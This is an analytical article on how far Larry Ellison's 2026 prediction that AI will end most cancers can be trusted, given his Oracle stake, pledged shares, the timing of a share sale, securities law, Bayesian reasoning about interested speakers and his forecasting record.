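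Ellison's pay hardly matters compared with his shares. Gerut (2026), in *Oracle gave Larry Ellison and his new co-CEOs nearly $1 billion*, reports a salary of $950,000 and a bonus of $4.9 million. He gains as much when the share price rises by half a cent. The options in the table let him buy shares at $280, so they are worth exercising only if the share price more than doubles. The two co-chief executives can buy at $308, so they need an even bigger rise. Their stakes matter too, because the company they run set the financial targets for fiscal 2030.

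Ellison has also used his shares as security for personal loans. As of 21 September, he had pledged 413 million of them, or 35.7% of his holding, according to CFi.CN's *Ellison Pledges Oracle Stock* (2026), a Chinese market report. That total included 67 million newly pledged shares (*Verpfändung*, 2026). The 413 million shares were worth about $57 billion in late September and $42 billion on 20 November.

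Oracle's board says the shares do not back margin loans, in which a lender can demand more security or sell the shares if the price falls. The board also believes Ellison can repay his debts without selling Oracle stock. He chairs the board, and the loan terms are not public, so it is hard to judge how much pressure a low share price puts on him.

Six days before the speech, *Larry Ellison Borrowed Against His Tesla and SpaceX Stock* (Ehsan, 2026) reported that Ellison had also pledged shares in Tesla and SpaceX to help fund his son's Warner Bros. purchase. Tesla is developing a humanoid robot called Optimus, so Ellison has a direct interest in robots as well as in the data centers behind them.

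### The week of the speech

| Date (2026) | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 22 June | Ellison adopts a plan to sell up to 50 million Oracle shares |
| 11 September | Oracle discloses the plan |
| 12 September | Oracle announces that Ellison has canceled it |
| 24 October | The plan would have expired |
| 27 October | Ellison's speech |
| 28 October | Oracle's investor day |
| 2 November | Oracle announces its $20 billion share and bond sale |
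| 18 November | Annual shareholders' meeting |

Ellison spoke six days before Oracle asked investors for $20 billion. Nobody appears to have published evidence that links the speech to the offering, though the timing looks convenient. Oracle can hardly have picked the conference date to suit the sale, because a conference that draws thousands of people to Las Vegas takes months to arrange, and Oracle had held the previous one in October too. It had more freedom over when to hold the investor day and when to sell, though it had also met investors during its conference week in 2025.

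Judging by the share price, investors paid little attention to the speech. They had a night to consider Ellison's prediction of an end to cancer, but the shares did not rise the next morning. On 28 October they stayed near $130, slightly below the previous day's close, until 2:20 p.m., according to the Foreign Policy Journal. They then jumped as executives presented the financial targets and the finance chief promised positive cash flow, and reached $148.48 (Hong Kong Economic Journal, *Oracle Expects 2030 Revenue of $225 Billion*). dpa-AFX's *Aktie im Fokus* (2026) also attributes the late rise to statements at the investor event. By the following week Oracle was selling shares for less than they had cost before Ellison spoke.

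The canceled plan is also poor evidence that he wanted to sell shares while investors were excited. It was a 10b5-1 plan, named after a rule that lets insiders arrange sales in advance when they hold no secret information. Directors have to wait at least 90 days before the first sale, so Ellison could have sold from about 20 September to 24 October, before the speech. The 50 million shares were also only 4% of his holding. Oracle gave no reason for the cancellation, which *Larry Ellison Cancels Plan To Sell $7.5 Billion In Oracle Stock* (Tiarsmith, 2026) says raises questions. Oracle (2026) did say he had no other plans to sell.

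Ellison gains from a high share price even when he isn't selling. His collateral is worth more, and Oracle can raise the same money by issuing fewer shares, which dilutes his stake less. The effect on his stake is small, though. If Oracle had sold its November shares at $131 instead of $116, he would own about a tenth of a percentage point more of the company.

### What the law lets a chairman predict

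In the US, the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 gives listed companies and their executives a "safe harbor" from private lawsuits over forward-looking statements, such as revenue projections and plans for new products. An investor who sues will usually lose if the company labeled the statement a forecast and gave meaningful warnings about what could go wrong. The investor will also lose without proof that the speaker knew the statement was false. An executive giving a speech can refer listeners to a written document for the detailed warnings.

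The safe harbor does not cover false statements about the present, or the financial statements in an annual report. It also does not stop the securities regulator from bringing its own case.

Oracle uses the standard warning almost everywhere. It added one to the two-sentence announcement that Ellison had canceled his share sales, and said there that it had no duty to update any statement. The slides for Ellison's presentation to investors include a similar warning (Oracle, 2025).

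The cancer prediction is probably even safer for Ellison legally than a revenue forecast. It does not mention Oracle's sales, and a court would likely call it puffery, meaning talk so vague or optimistic that no reasonable investor would rely on it. He would therefore probably face no legal penalty if most cancers still existed in 2036. Oracle could face a large penalty for giving a false figure for its debt, which is a good reason to trust the company's accounts more than Ellison's speeches.

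### Why interested claims can still be true

A person's financial interest in a claim can make their word weaker evidence for it, because they might well have said the same thing if it were false. The claim may still be true. A drug company has a financial interest in saying that its drug works, and some drugs do work.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, shows by how much:

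P(true | said) = P(true) × P(said | true) ÷ [P(true) × P(said | true) + P(false) × P(said | false)]

Take 1,000 predictions, of which 100 will come true, so a listener starts with a belief of 10% in each one. A promoter would make a prediction with a probability of 0.9 if it is true and 0.8 if it is false. A more careful speaker would make it with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.1. (All these numbers are invented.)

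| | Promoter | Careful speaker |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True predictions made, out of 100 | 90 | 60 |
| False predictions made, out of 900 | 720 | 90 |
| Share of the speaker's predictions that are true | 11% | 40% |

The promoter makes more of the true predictions than the careful speaker does, but raises the listener's confidence by only one percentage point, because the promoter is almost as likely to make a prediction if it is false as if it is true. The ratio of those two probabilities determines the size of the increase. It is 1.125 for the promoter and 6 for the careful speaker.

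The promoter's silence would be more informative. If the promoter said nothing about a prediction, the listener's belief in it should fall from 10% to about 5%. Ellison is probably much more like the promoter. It is hard to imagine Oracle's chairman telling his own customers that AI will do little for cancer patients, so people would have learned more if he had said that.

Some listeners treat a sales pitch as a reason to believe the opposite. That makes sense only if the speaker is more likely to make the claim when it is false, for example to distract from a failing business. If the promoter's probabilities of making the claim when it is true and when it is false were swapped, the listener's belief would fall only from 10% to 9%.

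The ratio also depends on what the speaker knows. Ellison sees Oracle's order book, its construction schedules and the prices its customers pay, so he may know something about demand for chips that others don't. He has no comparable knowledge of which tumors will respond to untested drugs. Even if he is perfectly honest, his predictions about cancer could therefore change a well-informed listener's beliefs only a little.

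### How much interest changes findings

Researchers have measured the effect of financial interests in several fields. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), a Cochrane review by Lundh and colleagues, compared manufacturer-sponsored drug and device studies with other studies. The sponsored ones were 27% more likely to report favorable results and 34% more likely to reach favorable conclusions. If half of the other studies reported favorable results, about 64% of the sponsored ones would. Companies may also choose to test products that are more likely to work, so bias may not account for the whole difference.

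Barnes and Bero found a far larger effect in *Why Review Articles on the Health Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions* (1998). Of the reviews by authors with links to the tobacco industry, 94% concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, compared with 13% of the other reviews. Passive smoking is harmful, so these percentages estimate how often each group would make the claim when it is false. Even if the industry-linked authors would always have made the claim when it was true, they would have been at most 1.06 times as likely to make it when it was true as when it was false. A reader who gave the claim a 10% chance of being true should have raised that to no more than 10.6% after reading one of their reviews.

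The two effects probably differ so much because a clinical trial has a protocol, a control group and a numerical result, while someone writing a review can choose which studies to stress. A keynote speaker has even more freedom, so the tobacco figures, though an extreme case, are a better guide to a speech than the trial figures.

Stock analysts work in a field closer to Ellison's. In *Equity analysts: Still too bullish* (2010), Goedhart, Raj and Saxena of McKinsey found that over 25 years analysts typically forecast earnings growth of 10% to 12% a year for large US companies, while actual growth was about 6%. That could be optimism, but Michaely and Womack (1999) isolated the effect of conflicts of interest by comparing analysts who were recommending the same kind of newly listed company. Over the next year, shares recommended by analysts whose own bank had brought the company to market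 did about 18 percentage points worse than shares recommended by other analysts.

These studies suggest how much a listener might reasonably discount Oracle's financial targets, which have numbers and dates that investors can check every quarter. For the cancer forecast, a listener would do better to ignore the speech and look at the clinical trials.

### Does Ellison believe it?

Ellison is probably sincere. His account of his mother's death is personal and detailed. He told the audience that he had read a lot about medicine by the time she died, and he called her death one of the hardest experiences of his life, according to Or-El. He was also giving large sums to cancer research long before Oracle had an AI business.

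He also made similar claims when Oracle was in much less trouble. In his keynote of 14 October 2025, he predicted early diagnosis of cancer and robot surgeons better than the best doctors (*Oracle at AI World 2025*, transcript). He described Mohs surgery, in which a doctor removes skin cancer layer by layer and checks each layer under a microscope, and said that a robot could see the cells without one. He also said he was involved in a project called the dog's nose, to build sensors that smell cancer. Oracle's share price was then more than twice what it was at the time of the 2026 speech, and Ellison was the second-richest person in the world (Cabral, *Oracle's Larry Ellison hails Musk, Zuckerberg and Altman as 'smartest engineers'*).

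So the fall in Oracle's shares did not cause Ellison to start talking about cancer. Oracle's need for money is harder to rule out as a cause, since the company borrowed heavily in the fiscal year that included the 2025 keynote. His claims also grew bolder as the share price fell, from diagnosing cancer earlier to ending most of it by a set date. But AI improved a great deal over the same year, and that may fully explain the bolder claims.

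Sincerity rules out lying as the reason for a false prediction, but sincere people can still be badly wrong. In *Managerial Miscalibration* (2013), Ben-David, Graham and Harvey surveyed finance chiefs, who had little reason to deceive anyone, and asked for ranges they were 80% sure would contain the stock market's return. The ranges contained it only 36% of the time.

A speaker who backs a forecast with money offers better evidence, and Ellison has more than $100 billion in Oracle. But that is a bet on demand for computing, and it can make money even if cancer death rates keep falling only at today's pace. His medical research is more relevant to the cancer forecast, and he has recently been cutting it back in both Oxford and Los Angeles.

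### His record as a forecaster

Nobody seems to have kept a complete tally of Ellison's predictions, and people tend to remember the striking ones, so it isn't possible to give him a fair score. Some of the best-known examples are:

- **The network computer.** In 1995 he called the personal computer a "ridiculous device" and predicted that cheap machines running software over a network would replace it. Oracle's version failed. Much software did move onto the network later, but people mostly used it on PCs and phones.
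- **Cloud computing.** In 2008 he dismissed the fashion for the term as "complete gibberish". He had invested early in companies that rented out software online, so he was partly objecting to the name. Still, Oracle entered cloud infrastructure years after Amazon.
- **Apple.** In 2013 he predicted that Apple would be much less successful without Steve Jobs, who had died two years earlier. It went on to become several times more valuable.
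- **National health records.** In June 2022, just after buying Cerner, he announced that Oracle would build a single national database of health records. More than four years later he was promising early adopters a patient portal along those lines.

Ellison predicts the general direction of technology much better than he predicts dates. That is a problem for his cancer forecast, because almost everyone agrees that treatment will improve, and people disagree about when.

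Ellison does change his mind. Cabral reports Ellison's admission that he had once been unsure how important AI would be. Oracle also used to back its own line of processors through its stake in Ampere, but in December 2025 it quoted Ellison as saying that designing its own chips was no longer strategic. Oracle made a pre-tax gain of $2.7 billion from selling the stake, so being wrong about the strategy was not expensive.

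Ellison also overstated what robots could already do in his 2025 keynote. He spoke as if robots already saw individual cells and cut between healthy tissue and cancer, and called the result "truly stunning to watch". No robot in routine surgical use worked that way. In 2026 he was more careful, saying that robots might be able to do this.

Oracle's own forecasts have been much more reliable, at least for revenue. In September 2025 the company predicted its results for the fiscal year to May 2026:

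| Fiscal 2026 | Forecast in September 2025 | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cloud infrastructure revenue | $18 billion | $18.1 billion |
| Total revenue | about $67 billion | $67.4 billion |
| Contracted backlog | more than $500 billion | $638 billion |
| Capital expenditure | about $35 billion | $55.7 billion |

Oracle was almost exactly right about what it would earn and far too low on what it would spend. Some of the extra spending was for contracts it had not yet signed, but investors who relied on the forecast still ended up with a company that had much more debt. Oracle has also raised its revenue estimate for fiscal 2027, from $85 billion in October 2025 to the $90 billion it confirmed in June 2026.

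This is a good record for a company growing so fast. However, nearly a third of fiscal 2026 had passed by September 2025, and customers had already signed contracts for much of the remaining revenue. The fiscal 2030 targets are much further off, and all the evidence so far suggests that a listener should worry more about their cost than about demand. Oracle's accuracy about revenue doesn't make Ellison's predictions about cancer more credible, because there are no signed contracts to base them on.

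### Forecasters with other stakes

One way to correct for Ellison's interests is to ask people with different ones.

| Forecaster | Main stake | View |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Elon Musk | Tesla's robots, AI models | Work becomes optional in 10 to 20 years |
| Demis Hassabis | Google's AI, an AI drug company | AI might help end disease within about a decade |
| Dario Amodei | Anthropic's AI models | 50 to 100 years of progress in biology in five to ten |
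| Sam Altman | OpenAI's AI models | Large benefits, but serious danger of losing control |
| Rebecca Siegel and William Dahut | A cancer charity that depends on donations | More people living with cancer as a chronic disease |
| Daron Acemoglu | His reputation as an economist | Less than 0.7% added to productivity in ten years |

The people who expect the fastest progress all sell AI, but they may sell it because they expect that progress. Someone who thinks AI will transform medicine has a good reason to start an AI company. The skeptics have interests too. A cancer charity would struggle to raise money for a disease that was about to disappear, and an economist who has published a low estimate may be slow to abandon it.

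Agreement among the optimists is weaker evidence than it would be if they had reached their views independently. Suppose each of four speakers has a likelihood ratio of 1.5. If their views were independent, together they would move a listener from 10% to 36%. If they all had the same incentives and relied on the same few results, they would count as little more than one speaker, who would move the listener to 14%. The right figure is between the two, probably nearer 14%, because these people know each other, do business together and discuss the same research.

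Altman's warning deserves more weight than his optimism, because it could put off customers and invite regulation. But warning that a product is dangerously powerful also promotes it as powerful.

The clearest statements against interest come from companies that report their own failures. GRAIL stood to gain if its cancer blood test succeeded, so listeners could believe it almost completely when it reported disappointing results. Good news can be just as credible if it goes against the speaker's interests. For example, a pension insurer loses money when its customers live longer than expected. If insurers began to charge more because they expected cancer deaths to halve by 2036, that would support Ellison's forecast much more strongly than another speech from someone who sells AI.
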